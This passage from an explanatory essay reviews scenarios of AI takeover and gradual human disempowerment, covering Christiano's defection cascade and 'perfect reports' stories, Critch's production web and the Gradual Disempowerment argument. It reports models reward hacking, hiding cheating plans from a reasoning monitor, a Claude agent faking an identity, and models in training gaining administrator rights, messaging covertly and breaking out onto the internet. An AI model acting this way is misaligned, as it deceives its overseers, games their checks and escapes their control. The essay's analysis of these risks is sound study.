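If $G$ is four times $b$, the system defects once $p$ is above 20%. Each failure elsewhere raises $p$, so every influence-seeking system has a threshold number of failures at which it defects.

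The numbers in this example are only illustrative. A hundred influence-seeking systems help run a country alongside many ordinary machines. The systems have different thresholds because some have more to lose than others. Then a storm breaks five of the ordinary machines.

| Influence-seeking systems | Threshold (failures so far) | Total failures once they defect |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 15 |
| 15 | 15 | 30 |
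| 75 | 30 | 105 |

The storm sets off a cascade in which all hundred systems defect. If it had broken only four machines, none of the systems would have defected. If people had replaced eight of the fifteen systems in the middle group with faithful ones, the failures would have stopped at 22.

Thresholds are likely to fall as a country depends more on AI, because it takes fewer failures to make recovery impossible. If every threshold in the example had been twice as high some years earlier, the same storm would have caused no defections then. Christiano likewise says in his talk that the more easily AIs could take over together, the less stable the situation is.

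A government can break up a planned revolt by intercepting the plotters' messages or persuading one of them to change sides. These methods would not stop the cascade, because each system reacts to failures it can observe itself and makes no sacrifice for the others. Keeping some services that people can run by hand would help more.

The line between a cascade and a coalition can be unclear. Christiano compared the cascade to a human revolt or coup, in which it makes sense to join only if enough others will, and he thought AIs might signal to one another that it was time to act. Such a signal wouldn't bind anyone, so it isn't an agreement. But if AIs passed up safe opportunities for years to avoid spoiling a shared one, they would be a coalition.

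People could also lose control without any visible disaster. Military leaders might give an order and find that their automated forces ignore it. They would probably panic and try to respond, but they would have to work through other automated institutions, which might ignore them too.

### A world of perfect reports

In *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (Christiano, 2021), the machines act without waiting for a disaster. "Outer" refers to the goal that people train an AI for. The AIs in the story learn the goal they were given, but that goal is wrong. Christiano published the story soon after a similar one by Andrew Critch.

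AI begins to run factories, warehouses and construction, and then to design them. People make a lot of money. The American defence establishment wants the boom to be at least as fast as China's. Before long, nobody can tell by looking at a factory design whether it is good, so people judge the AIs by results. Some early results are bad. A financial adviser puts a client's money into a Ponzi scheme, and a factory colludes with its auditors to report an excellent quarter. In a war game, drones let the enemy take a city and corrupt the communications so everything looks fine.

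People find good solutions to these problems. They penalise an AI if anyone later discovers a fraud, they audit the auditors, and they back up each camera with a hundred others. The AIs learn to avoid anything that people might ever discover to be a problem. For years this works well, and people are healthier, better educated and mostly happy.

But AIs now build the cameras, collect the data and investigate the complaints, and people have trained all of them to make sure that no trouble is ever reported. A factory might be making weapons, and people can find out only by asking another AI. People also train AIs to warn them of hidden dangers, but these AIs can always produce a frightening story, and people can no longer tell which stories are true. They could have shut everything down earlier, but a country that did so alone would have become militarily irrelevant.

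In the end, machines take over or destroy the sensors, seize the data centres and permanently replace the training data with good news. The reports remain perfect while the machines stop or kill anyone who tries to intervene.

Every machine in this story tries to make things look good to people rather than serve them faithfully. That goal is close to what people want until the machines can control what people see. The machines also don't need to make a deal to act together, because each one is trying to produce good reports everywhere.

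Christiano did not present this as the most likely future. In the story, alignment is harder, society is more competent and the outcome is worse than he expects. He thought AIs might well commit large-scale fraud and theft much earlier, until the institutions meant to correct them broke down. In one of his variations, each AI cares only about the data used to train its own copy, so it only has to seize its own hardware. The story also has only about three years pass between the first strange changes and AI far beyond human ability. He found it much less frightening if people had longer to solve the problems.

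### The objection from economics

To an economist, an AI that works for someone is an agent, like a lawyer or a manager. An agent who knows things the employer cannot check can often get extra income, called agency rent, and the employer may get less of what she wanted. In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, Hanson (2019) argued that economists' decades of research on these problems doesn't support Christiano's fears.

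Hanson would expect losses to unfaithful agents to grow roughly in proportion to what agents achieve. If AI doubled what people get done, it might also double these losses, but people would still be better off. For people to end up worse off, the losses would have to grow much faster than the gains. He argued that economic theory gives no sign that cleverer agents cause this, since economists usually assume perfectly rational agents and still find modest losses. He gave the example of a rich twelve-year-old who needs someone to manage her wealth, and suspected that she would do better with more capable managers.

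The researcher Stuart Armstrong answered with examples of child kings in *And the AI would have got away with it too, if...* (Armstrong, 2019). Edward V of England lost his throne, and probably his life, to his protector, who became Richard III. Athitayawong, the ten-year-old king of Ayutthaya in what is now Thailand, reigned for 36 days before his main administrator deposed him. Armstrong argued that economists find modest losses because they study places where courts and rivals punish cheating. A commenter objected that he had picked the unlucky cases, and that the useful comparison is whether child rulers lose their thrones more often than adults do. The objection is fair, but Armstrong's main point stands, because Hanson's argument depends on institutions that can still punish the AIs.

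Christiano answered that he does not expect unusually large agency losses. People may well be richer with AI than without it. But the AIs will have gained wealth and influence too, and people care about their share of influence over the future, not only their wealth. He compared this to the rise of China, which makes Americans better off as long as it does not lead to conflict. People could be richer than ever and still be weaker than the AIs in a war, like the human owners in Hanson's economy.

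This answer narrows the disagreement but doesn't end it. How much influence AIs gain depends partly on the size of their agency rents, which economists know something about. Rents tend to be higher when work is hard to check, and AI will do a lot of work that people cannot check. They tend to be lower when many agents compete for the same job, and AIs are easy to copy. Hanson also noted that owners could keep most of what AIs earn, as slave owners did. But economists have hardly studied agents who are smarter than their employers, and economic models usually leave out what agents later do with their gains.

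Hanson added that it was too early to work on such problems because no one yet knew the details of powerful AI. That was reasonable in 2019, but researchers now have capable systems to study.

### Models that cheat on their tests

Much of what Part I describes on a large scale already happens on a small scale. Researchers use the term "reward hacking" for cases where a model gets a high score in a way its designers did not want. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reviews the evidence. In a 2025 test by the evaluation group METR, the rate of reward hacking was 80%. It was still 80% when the instructions added a request not to cheat, and 95% when they asked for methods the designer probably intended.

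Newer models cheat too. METR found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of its attempts at an early version of one programming test. The software company Cursor had another model review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at a different test. The reviewer judged that in 63% of the successful attempts, Opus 4.8 had found a known solution instead of working one out. These tests may have been unusually easy to cheat on. In real programming sessions, the research group Transluce often found models lying about their success or weakening the checks on their work, but severe cases appeared in only about 2% of the transcripts.

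The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested five models on cybersecurity tasks, and all of them sometimes tried to cheat. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 did so 14.1% of the time, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. When the testers asked the models about it afterwards, the models called their behaviour wrong less than half the time, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*.

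It is unclear whether models cheat more often as they improve. AISI found no clear trend. According to Rogero, two other studies found that more capable models generally cheat more, with one model family as an exception in each, and a third found that they cheat less. However, the methods of cheating have become more sophisticated. The mixed evidence on frequency would weaken Christiano's argument more if models were also getting easier to check, but researchers at the Chinese company Alibaba expect checking to become the bottleneck in AI programming.

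Part II has less direct support. Most of these models seem to cheat for a good score on the task in front of them, which is different from seeking influence for years. A model that cheats in 80% of its attempts also doesn't appear trustworthy. But some experiments show how training could produce a model that appears more trustworthy. OpenAI researchers used a monitor to read a model's written reasoning and penalised the model for planning to cheat. The model could learn to keep such plans out of its reasoning and cheat anyway. Anthropic found that models that learned to cheat in training also became more likely to deceive people and sabotage safety research. Further training on human ratings removed this behaviour from casual conversations but not from more complex tasks. Telling the models during training that cheating was allowed worked better, though not perfectly.

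An incident at OpenAI in 2026 resembled the stories more closely. For over two months, models in training exploited an internal system, first to pass messages to one another and later to gain administrator rights. OpenAI noticed only when the system crashed in early July. It revoked these rights, fixed the weaknesses and continued training. Within days the models found another way to communicate, and soon afterwards they broke out onto the internet and attacked the AI company Hugging Face, apparently to cheat on their tests. As in the 2021 story, people corrected the failure they saw and the models found another route. But the models cooperated through messages, so this was closer to a coalition than to a cascade without communication.

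### Christiano's warning in Toronto

Christiano repeated his worry in November 2026 at the Hinton Lectures, a series hosted by Geoffrey Hinton. Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, quotes him as seeing "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". He meant a world in which AI systems make the decisions and a person would have as little chance of stopping them as of stopping the American military (Wells, 2026, *Driverless*). As in 2019, the underlying problem in Field's summary is that training rewards AIs for high scores rather than for really helping people, and that they are learning to game the grading.

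His example came from an AISI test in which a Claude agent posted malicious code on a public website for programmers. When a human maintainer got in its way, the agent created a false identity to argue that the code was acceptable. AISI counted 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet in 122 attempts at two tasks, according to its incident report, quoted in Willison (2026). The models had their safety filters turned off, and AISI knows of no resulting harm. The agent was pursuing a task it had been set, so the case shows how far a model may go for a score but provides little evidence about whether it would seek influence for its own sake.

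Christiano also warned that AIs can notice when people are testing them and already adjust to what they think the tester wants (Gibbs 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*). In a crisis, AIs could recruit human allies and confuse the public about whether an AI, a company or the government was to blame, which would make it harder to stop a cascade early. He thinks better grading will help only for the next few generations of models (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*).

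Since publishing *What failure looks like* in 2019, Christiano has come to describe AI going from moderate effects to superhuman ability in just a few months. He had written there that if progress were fast enough, the same problems would occur inside one laboratory instead of across the world. In that case, AI might never become as widespread as his stories assume, and the danger would look more like a takeover by one company's AIs.

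### Testing Part I and Part II separately

The slow loss of control in Part I does not require the AIs to agree or even communicate. Each system improves its score on its own measure, and their resistance to reform adds up. Faithful AIs would prevent most of this loss, because a faithful adviser would tell a lawmaker that a popular law was not working. But an owner who cared only about profit could still tell a faithful AI to manipulate customers. Clarke suspected that something like Part I could happen even if researchers worked out how to make AI faithful.

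Removing competition would slow Part I down and give people more time to fix problems, but it wouldn't remove the cause. Even a company without rivals has to use some measure to judge work it doesn't understand. New York's police force, for example, has no competitor in the city, but its officers still distorted the crime figures.

The sudden defection in Part II could also happen without agreements among the AIs, as the threshold example shows, but not if every AI were faithful. A storm could still set off a chain of failures in automated services, perhaps with terrible results, but no influence-seeking systems would be left to keep people from rebuilding. Christiano sees the presence of such systems after the breakdown as the main difference between his story and an ordinary accident.

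Without competitive pressure, training could still produce influence-seeking systems, so Part II remains possible. But people could test AIs for longer and understand them better before depending on them. The 2021 story relies more on competition. The people in it see the danger while they can still shut the machines down, but they carry on, mainly because China might not stop.

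## Critch's automated companies and the dispute over faithful AIs

Competition matters even more in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, which Andrew Critch published in 2021, shortly before Christiano's story of perfect reports. Critch imagined automated companies that trade with one another until they no longer need people, and people eventually die out, though no company plans this. He wanted to show that this could happen whichever companies or AIs took part. Christiano and others replied in the comments that it could happen only if the AIs had stopped serving their owners.

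### The production web

The story begins when researchers publish a new method that combines language and planning. Software companies use it to build "management assistants", which analyze a company's cash flows, messages and working methods and recommend more profitable decisions. Managers soon find that the assistants can direct staff without them and can settle some conflicts between colleagues. The assistants spread through nearly every industry and replace managers at many levels, sometimes including the chief executive, and companies that keep people in charge fall behind.

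The most automated companies negotiate fastest and begin to trade mainly with one another. They supply materials, land, construction and electricity. A new kind of manufacturer joins them. Its robots can build almost anything if they have a site, power, raw materials and a few 3D printers to start with. Critch calls this group of companies the production web, and it can keep going without buying anything from outside. One of the companies develops software that does engineering, including improving the management software. Within a few years, software and robots replace the human workers at most of these companies, and the workers leave with very generous retirement packages.

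At first people benefit, because the web sells them many goods at very low prices. But human-run banks are too slow for the companies, which start paying one another in digital currencies, and auditors can no longer trace the payments. Courts can't do much either, because competition law mainly protects consumers and it is hard to argue that such cheap goods harm them.

The companies still have human board members, but they are overwhelmed and cannot tell whether their companies are serving people or merely appeasing them. Each company roughly tries to produce as much as possible in its own industry, but its real goals are encoded in a huge network of numbers that nobody can read. Developers tuned those numbers for productive business practices in the early days of the software. By the time everyone agrees that the companies' goals are incompatible with human survival, the factories are everywhere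 and well defended, and people depend on them for basic needs. The companies no longer have reason to please people. They gradually use up or destroy what people need and machines do not, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen, until nobody can survive.

### Robots that sell to robots

Scott Alexander described a similar economy in 2016, in *Ascended Economy?*. He started with a company that makes batteries for electric cars. Its inventor wants to improve the world, its workers support their families, its chief executive wants a yacht and its shareholders are saving for retirement. A mother buys one of the cars to take her child to soccer practice. Then the company replaces the inventor with a design program, the workers with robots and the chief executive with software. An automated fund buys the shares, and the batteries go into trucks that carry raw materials for other automated companies.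 Each replacement is good for profits, but by the end nobody gets anything out of the company.

Alexander doubted that a whole economy would end up like this. The first companies sold things to people, and later ones sold things to those companies, so every company should serve some human wish, at least indirectly. People should also be the final owners of everything. He thought the exception would be a closed loop that forms by accident. For example, one company might turn steel into mining robots, and another might use mining robots to produce steel. If each accepted the other's product as payment, both could grow without any human customers. A small accident of this kind has already happened, when two pricing programs raised the price of a book on fly genetics to more than $20 million.

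He also worried that errors could build up along long chains of companies. If a hundred companies stand between a mine and the nearest human customer, and each slightly misjudges what the next one wants, the mine may end up doing something that no person wants. But he did not expect to see an ascended economy, because he thought a superintelligence would probably emerge in a laboratory first.

*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a research agenda by Critch and David Krueger, brought the idea closer to Critch's later story. People can influence companies today partly because companies need them as workers and customers. Once automated corporations can sustain and expand an economy without people, people lose this bargaining power. Critch and Krueger argue that most possible conditions on Earth would kill people, so the waste and resource use of such an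 economy would be dangerous unless someone carefully limited them. They mention that people might still be saved if the leading automated corporations coordinated to give them something like welfare payments and environmental protection, even though people no longer produced anything.

### Four versions with the same ending

Critch calls what drives his story a "robust agent-agnostic process". His example is a group of friends walking to a restaurant. If one of them gets distracted, she catches up, and it doesn't matter who walks in front. Someone who wants to keep one friend away from the restaurant may find it easier to persuade the whole group to go elsewhere. Critch argues that, in the same way, repairing or closing one company would not stop the production web, because competition would put another in its place.

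To illustrate this, he told the story four times.

| Version | What AI takes over first | How people lose track of the companies |
|---|---|---|
| 1a | Management | The companies replace bank money with digital currencies |
| 1b | Engineering | As in 1a |
| 1c | Management | Banks automate too, and countries relax their rules to attract business |
| 1d | Bargaining between companies | Automated organisations spread too fast and choose much of the news |

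In version 1c, regulators do demand detailed reports. But countries that require less reporting attract the automated companies and their economies boom, so stricter countries either loosen their rules or lose importance. Some people ask their governments to shut the web down. The governments find they could do so only by fighting a civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them.

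Critch concludes that one can predict the outcome from the competitive pressure without knowing who will automate what, or when. He wrote all four endings himself, so they illustrate his claim but cannot prove it. In all four, the companies' real goals are also unreadable and differ from what people want, so comparing the endings can't show whether competition or those goals cause the outcome. That would take a fifth version with equally fierce competition but faithful AIs, and most of the dispute in the post's comments is about how that version would end.

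### Three organisations divide the Earth

Version 1d takes less than two years to reach its last stage. A company launches a digital currency and, to get people to use it, gives away software for "decentralised autonomous organisations" (DAOs), which are run by software. The DAOs look for profitable deals between companies, arrange them by email and keep a share of the profits. Dozens exist after two months, and after five months they have arrangements with almost every major company.

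One DAO buys control of many real estate companies and builds free homes, 100,000 a day by the end of the first year. This lowers the value of existing houses, and many homeowners receive free cars and yachts so that they won't call for regulation. Other DAOs run news sites that present all this favourably. Early in the second year, a DAO persuades every nuclear power to give up its weapons, after sending armed drones to some of the leaders.

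Three DAOs then begin to cover the Earth with factories that build more factories. Each factory takes about six hours to assemble and produces five more every day until it runs out of materials. With unlimited materials, one factory would become about 60 million in ten days. One DAO expands faster than the others, but to avoid a conflict they agree to divide the Earth and the space above it into three sectors. Each DAO fortifies its own sector in case of a later war. People die out for lack of resources, as in the other versions.

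This agreement makes the three DAOs a coalition, because the leader gives up a chance to take more. But people would probably die without the agreement too. If the DAOs had raced, their factories would still have covered the planet, and a war between them might have killed people sooner. The agreement would matter only if a war would have destroyed most of the factories, or if a losing DAO would have protected people in return for their help.

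The armed drones are a bigger problem for Critch's explanation. A company that threatens heads of state is doing more than competing for customers. A faithful AI would not make such threats unless its owner wanted it to, and a DAO may not have an owner to be faithful to.

### Why a faithful company would stop serving its shareholders

The AI researcher Vanessa Kosoy, one of the first commenters, argued that the AIs in the story do not pursue their owners' goals. People would have the same problem with a single AI, she said, so she saw nothing specifically multipolar in the story. Critch asked her to point to a particular decision that showed the AIs failing to pursue their owners' goals.

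Christiano took up her objection, arguing that a faithful company would also automate its work, trade with other automated companies and produce as efficiently as it could, but would then use the proceeds as its shareholders wished. People under competitive pressure already produce and save a lot, and most of what they make eventually turns into things that people want. He saw no reason for this to change if faithful AIs did the producing. If oxygen ran short, a faithful company would work as hard to secure oxygen for its owners as electricity for its factories. It would also explain the danger to its board long before the shortage.

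Another commenter doubted that companies serve their shareholders even now, because raising the share price is not the same as benefiting the people who own the shares. A shareholder may live in a town the company pollutes, be a customer it exploits, or have invested in a rival it ruins. An AI that aimed only to raise the share price could therefore harm shareholders from the beginning.

Critch answered Christiano with the example of an automated chief executive. At first the AI meets the board regularly, and the directors correct it when its decisions are not what they want. These meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the AI to act without them more and more often. The AI may warn that its decisions will then match the board's wishes less well. The directors tell it to go ahead, because "done is better than perfect". Every board wishes the others would stop, but the boards cannot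 agree to stop together, and antitrust law may not help.

This is a coordination failure, and a faithful chief executive would understand it as well as its board does. It could offer a rival company a contract under which each keeps its meetings as long as the other does. One commenter asked why the AIs in Critch's story never propose anything like this, and a good reason is hard to find when only two companies are involved. Such a contract would be much harder to negotiate and enforce among thousands of companies in many countries, and governments might have to require the meetings instead.

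### Faithfulness as a matter of degree

Critch treats alignment as a quantity, and didn't want to classify the automated chief executive as simply faithful or unfaithful. He thinks it is dangerous to round a number very close to 1 up to 1. He pointed out that $1^{1{,}000{,}000}$ is 1, but $0.9999^{1{,}000{,}000}$ is very different (about $4 \times 10^{-44}$).

Suppose each decision has a 99.99% chance of being one the owners would accept. A company that makes a thousand decisions a day will make a million in less than three years. Some of them will almost certainly be bad, but the expected number is only a hundred, and an AI that aims to serve its owners would look for these and correct them. The 0.01% chance of a bad decision matters if a single one can be fatal, or if each one makes the next one worse.

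A commenter suggested a better example of how small flaws could add up. Imagine AIs that give 90% weight to human values and 10% to their own control of resources. Suppose there are a hundred of them, and each can seize one unit of resources at a cost of 0.1 units of human welfare. To the AI that does it, one seizure is worth

$$0.1 \times 1 - 0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.01,$$

so each AI goes ahead. Once all of them have done so, human welfare has fallen by 10 units, and by its own standards each AI is worse off by $0.9 \times 10 - 0.1 \times 1 = 8.9$. None of them would seize anything if it cared only about human welfare.

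The numbers are invented, but they show how a large group of nearly faithful AIs could do great harm without any agreement among themselves, and even without wanting to. An agreement would save them and the people they care about. The commenter doubted that this could happen with very capable AIs, because AIs that are bad at bargaining would probably also be bad at acquiring resources.

Christiano accepted that alignment comes in degrees, but he did not consider the automated chief executive a borderline case. To him, an AI that keeps its board happy from day to day while drifting away from what the board really wants was "a paradigm example of being misaligned". He took the same view of an AI that behaves well only when people can check, although it knows that its other actions will lead to their deaths. He also noted that the companies in the story end up giving their shareholders nothing,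 so they are not maximising profit in the normal sense either.

Another commenter thought the disagreement might depend on how much work the meetings involve. If a small team can correct the AI in a couple of days, it was only slightly misaligned, and society could stay safe for a long time by protecting such meetings from competitive pressure. If correcting it takes much of the effort that went into training it, the AI was badly misaligned. Christiano's story of perfect reports describes a third possibility, where checking works for years and then fails.

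### What honest advisers would tell governments

Carl Shulman, who wrote about superorganisms in 2010, asked who could stop the production web. He put the American economy at more than $20 trillion, the combined economies of the United States, its NATO allies and Japan at more than $40 trillion, and China's at more than $14 trillion. The AI and computing industries were even more concentrated. He argued that these countries regulate companies, have invaded small countries for reasons much less serious than preventing their own extinction, and have managed not to destroy one another with nuclear weapons.

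Shulman argued that if AIs were faithful enough not to lie about a coming catastrophe, AI advisers would tell the leaders of the great powers that they and everyone else were going to die. These powers are few enough to reach an agreement, and rich enough to accept a large economic cost and still stay ahead of smaller rivals. He thought their leaders would treat the threat like nuclear war, where they fear for their own lives, rather than like climate change, where most of the benefits of acting go to other people. The argument would fail if AI allowed tiny companies or countries to match the great powers before anyone could stop them.

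Critch was less confident. He saw at least a 10% chance that two or more cultures would keep giving up control over their technology until people died out. Shulman granted that even with faithful AI advisers, the United States and China might wreck the world by knowingly taking enormous risks, but he thought this unlikely. He thought competition was dangerous mainly because it makes people give untrustworthy AIs too much freedom.

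In another of Critch's stories, two countries each build a system that monitors the other's weapons and automatically responds to an attack with all-out war. One system malfunctions, and everyone dies. Having people give the final order makes little difference, because they have instructions to retaliate and the system gives them false information.

A commenter adapted this story to test Shulman's argument. In this version, the AIs are faithful but worse at military strategy than the leaders believe. They honestly recommend threats that leave no time to reconsider, and a war begins that nobody can stop in time. Sceptics replied that leaders were unlikely to hand over such decisions completely and irreversibly, and that AIs powerful enough to make them should be able to forecast the danger. The commenter answered that leaders might overrate an AI because it was excellent at other things, and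 that states have trusted overconfident military bureaucracies before.

This is the exchange's most convincing case of faithful AIs causing a catastrophe. But it depends on mistakes and a military rivalry, while the production web is supposed to need only an ordinary market.

### The growth-minded subculture

Christiano thought companies that only want to grow would gain on the others far too slowly to matter, for the reasons in his savings argument. Taxes would slow them further, since taxes usually move more money from savers to spenders than such companies would gain. Critch replied that ignoring human values could be a much larger advantage in the early years, and told a story about two rival cultures.

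Cultures A and B both have advanced AI and want to preserve human values. Within A, a subculture comes to care more about efficient business than about those values. Its AIs do what it wants. The change is too subtle for the leaders of A and B to meet about it. The subculture builds fully automated companies, which make A so productive that it begins to threaten B. By then A's leaders are too weak to suppress the subculture, and B allows a similar one to develop in order to keep up. Power gradually passes to people who do not care whether humanity survives, and eventually they too lose control.

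Christiano asked why the subculture would outgrow people who care about human welfare but invest just as much. Critch answered that the easiest way for B to gain influence is often to invest in the subculture's companies or copy them. As these companies become common, they can coordinate because they share the same simple goal, an advantage that Wei Dai had suggested for groups with unified values. Critch wrote that the parts of each culture in charge of production end up cooperating "really well with each other" and together overwhelm the cultures they came from. At every step, each part does what its own culture wants, which is to work faster and keep up with the rival.

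Christiano tested this by imagining that the United States and China both have widget industries, and asking why the two industries would cooperate better than the two countries do. The industries might share what they know about making widgets. But an American company that gave its knowledge to Chinese competitors would earn less than one that sold it, so competition would work against the company that gave it away. The United States would also want the company to sell its knowledge for as much as possible. Christiano concluded that competition rewards companies for making money rather than for wanting the world to have more widgets.

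Critch replied that two automated monopolies could agree to charge each other less if both gained from it. That is true, as it is for the engine maker and car maker in the discussion of mergers, but companies that care about people can make such deals too. Christiano had asked for a form of cooperation that would let the production-minded companies overwhelm everyone else, and cheaper supplies would not obviously let them do that. Critch's argument also depends on the claim that companies with simple goals bargain much better than companies with complicated ones. That may be true, but nobody in the exchange gave evidence for it.

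This weakens the claim that competition alone is enough. If the producers only compete, owners with faithful companies can compete too, and they lose ground slowly, if at all. If the producers unite against their home countries, the scenario depends on something close to a coalition. Their goals must also have drifted from what those countries wanted, which means that someone's AI was not faithful or that some owners never cared about people.

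Faithful companies could still ruin things that nobody owns. Like Alexander's fish farmers, a thousand companies could each add a little pollution to the air because the harm falls mostly on other people. This could be serious, but governments have dealt with many such problems through laws and taxes, and faithful AIs would help them foresee this one.

### How readers judged the story

Rohin Shah, who summarised both 2021 stories for his AI alignment newsletter, found them similar and plausible. In his view, each depends on people failing to make their AIs faithful and failing to coordinate to slow down. If either failure disappeared or became much less severe, the stories would no longer seem very plausible. Critch agreed.

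They disagreed more about what researchers should do. Critch thought that technology companies would try hard to make their AIs do what they want anyway, so an additional researcher could do more good by working on cooperation among companies, states and AIs. Christiano answered that few people were working on faithful AI at the time, and that a field cannot grow quickly just when society needs it. He also thought the story contradicted itself, because companies that care so much about reliable AI adopt AIs that eventually leave their owners with nothing. Critch answered that companies only need an AI to be reliable enough to give them an advantage, which is a lower standard than being safe in an economy full of such AIs. Shah guessed that work on faithful AI was somewhat more useful, but thought a researcher's own interests mattered more than this difference.

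Later reviewers were divided too. One made everyone they mentored study the post and considered it among the most important ever written about AI disasters, because it shows that a disaster doesn't require a single agent to take over the world. But they doubted that companies always adopt the most efficient method, since large ones can stay inefficient for a long time and customers may object. Another reviewer thought the post was well written but distracted readers from the bigger problem of AIs with goals of their own.

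### Companies that imitate their managers

Critch and Russell (2023) use a revised version of the story in *TASRA*, a classification of large-scale risks from AI, as an example of harm for which no single institution is responsible. They compare the automated companies to the oil industry, which people built and now find hard to regulate. They also cite the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading programs from many firms interacted and wiped more than $1 trillion off American shares within minutes. People were able to reverse that damage.

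In this version, the companies learn their goals by imitating human business leaders, and end up pursuing a mix of profit, size, market share and social status. This partly answers Christiano, because managers sometimes expand a company to make themselves more important, even when shareholders would prefer the money, and an AI could learn the same habit. But it also means the companies were never fully faithful to their shareholders.

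The ending is less certain than in the 2021 version. In the best case, people manage to shut down the web of companies and then suffer decades of economic hardship, possibly with famine. Otherwise they fight a war against the companies or die out before they can organise a defence. To prevent this, Critch and Russell want institutions that monitor the automated economy as a whole and assess whether people can still shut it down. Companies might have to report how they use computing power, as they already do for controlled substances.

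### Obedient AIs and owners who accept extinction

In October 2024, Critch changed the story more fundamentally in *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI*. He now called the process "industrial dehumanization" and allowed that the AIs might be perfectly obedient. The danger comes from some of the people they obey, who do not mind if machines replace humanity. He expects between 1% and 10% of people to tolerate this and to gain power as the economy shifts towards machines, until these people die too. His personal impression, from conversations with hundreds of colleagues rather than a survey, is that more than 1% of AI developers, and perhaps as many as 10%, already feel this way.

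This is a much better answer to Christiano's 2021 question. Faithful companies stop serving people because their owners no longer want them to. The owners might not even have to accept extinction. Critch's 2021 post quotes an example from Katja Grace about a businessman called Bob. An AI makes Bob's business a great success and shapes the distant future, which Bob doesn't care about, according to its own values. This outcome requires both an owner who is indifferent to the distant future and an AI with its own goals.

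But the new version also depends on a minority prevailing over everyone else. One commenter pointed out that most economic and political power belongs to people who would strongly oppose human extinction. The hard part would be agreeing that extinction was coming and what to do about it, and AI could help with both. This resembles Shulman's argument, and Critch would have to explain why the majority, with faithful AIs of its own, failed to act for years.

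Critch proposes strengthening industries that serve people rather than machines, such as healthcare, farming, education and entertainment. Companies in these industries make money only as long as there are people, so they have a reason to lobby for human survival. He co-founded a business that uses AI to collect patients' medical records, research their questions and prepare them for appointments. A reader asked how people could keep laws that favour such industries once they had no economic, political or military power. Critch replied that people must keep some of this power to survive, almost by definition, which is true but does not explain how they would keep it.

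In the discussion under his 2021 story, Christiano wrote that AI progress brings many dangers besides unfaithful AIs, but that faithful AIs would be enough to avoid the production web.

### The production web and the three questions

The slower versions of the production web require no agreements beyond ordinary sales contracts, so banning secret deals between AIs would not prevent them. Such a ban might still weaken the advantage that Critch expects growth-minded companies to have.

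If every AI were faithful to its owner, boards would learn the truth about their companies in time to act, which would probably stop the 2021 scenario. The 2024 version could still happen, because its AIs obey people who accept the outcome. A war caused by misjudged threats would also remain possible.

Without competitive pressure, a board would lose nothing by continuing to meet, and a country could keep strict rules without losing its industry to other countries. An unfaithful AI might still deceive a patient board. But people would have little reason to put it in charge of a whole company before they understood it, and a single bad company could not force the others to follow.

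## Losing influence over the economy, culture and the state

In Critch's scenario, automated companies stop protecting people once they no longer need human workers or customers. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) extend this reasoning to culture and government in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that institutions serve people fairly well today largely because they need people's work, spending, taxes and obedience. As AI comes to provide these instead, people could gradually lose their influence, without a battle, until they can't win it back.

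People influence institutions deliberately when they vote, go on strike or boycott a company. They also influence them without trying, because a government whose workers go hungry collects less tax, and a company whose products nobody wants goes bankrupt. Kulveit and colleagues think this unintended influence may matter more, and is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it. Governments have seized property and committed genocide, but they always depended on people, and those that failed to meet basic human needs eventually collapsed.

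### Richer people with less say

In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, and about 60% of GDP goes to workers. These consumers and workers are mostly the same people. Someone can buy a cup of coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas want to earn money, and she can pay for it because somebody wants her work too. If AI did the work, workers would no longer receive most of the money, and companies would have less reason to care what they want.

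Hanson and Bostrom also describe falling wages. Kulveit and colleagues add that AI may start replacing people before it can do their jobs well. A student who expects AI to translate documents by the time she graduates will study something else, and translation agencies will stop training beginners. The shortage of translators then becomes another reason to use AI. Regulation also favours AI, because employers must follow minimum wage and safety rules and pay social security contributions for human workers, while few such rules apply to AI.

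Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people stay as rich as they are or get richer, but their share of influence shrinks. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet even basic needs. In an invented example, the American economy grows 100-fold while consumer spending grows fivefold. Consumers are much richer, but their spending falls from 70% of the economy to 3.5%, and most of the rest may go to computing centres whose purpose no person understands. If AI companies then bid up the price of land and energy until food and housing cost ten times as much, the same consumers can afford only half as much food and housing as today, though entertainment might still cost them almost nothing.

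Kulveit and colleagues consider even the first outcome an enormous loss, because humanity could no longer decide what to do with most of its resources. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds that the loss is permanent only if people have no realistic way to regain their influence, and that depending on machines does not necessarily leave them without one.

### Ideas that spread without human believers

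Kulveit and colleagues define culture broadly, to include beliefs, values and customs as well as art. They describe it as evolving, with ideas competing and surviving if people pass them on. Ideas have depended on people to spread, which has limited how harmful they could become. The Shakers, an American sect that forbade sex, have almost died out because they had no children and found too few converts. An ideology that AIs write, recommend and repeat to one another would not have this limit, so it could keep spreading while it ruined the people who believed it.

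The chatbot personality Sydney is a mostly harmless example of culture that survived partly because machines could easily learn and reproduce it. Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes took on this moody and occasionally hostile personality in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about them, and the texts ended up in the training data of later models. A few lines of instructions could then bring out a similar personality in models from other companies, such as Meta's Llama 3.1. Early on, though, Sydney spread mostly because people were curious about it.

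AI could also speed up cultural change. Societies took years to learn to deal with spam and to recognise that social media can be addictive. An AI system could test a huge number of messages and find the most addictive ones long before people learned to resist them.

Relative disempowerment in culture might not look like a decline. Kulveit and colleagues compare it to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America. Modern tools help their artists make more elaborate work and reach more people, and tribes have closer ties with one another, but their cultures have little influence on the countries around them. Human culture might similarly flourish at the edge of a culture that AIs mostly make for each other. The comparison illustrates the result better than the cause, since these peoples lost much of their land to force, and the scenario is supposed to happen without force.

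### Governments that live off AI

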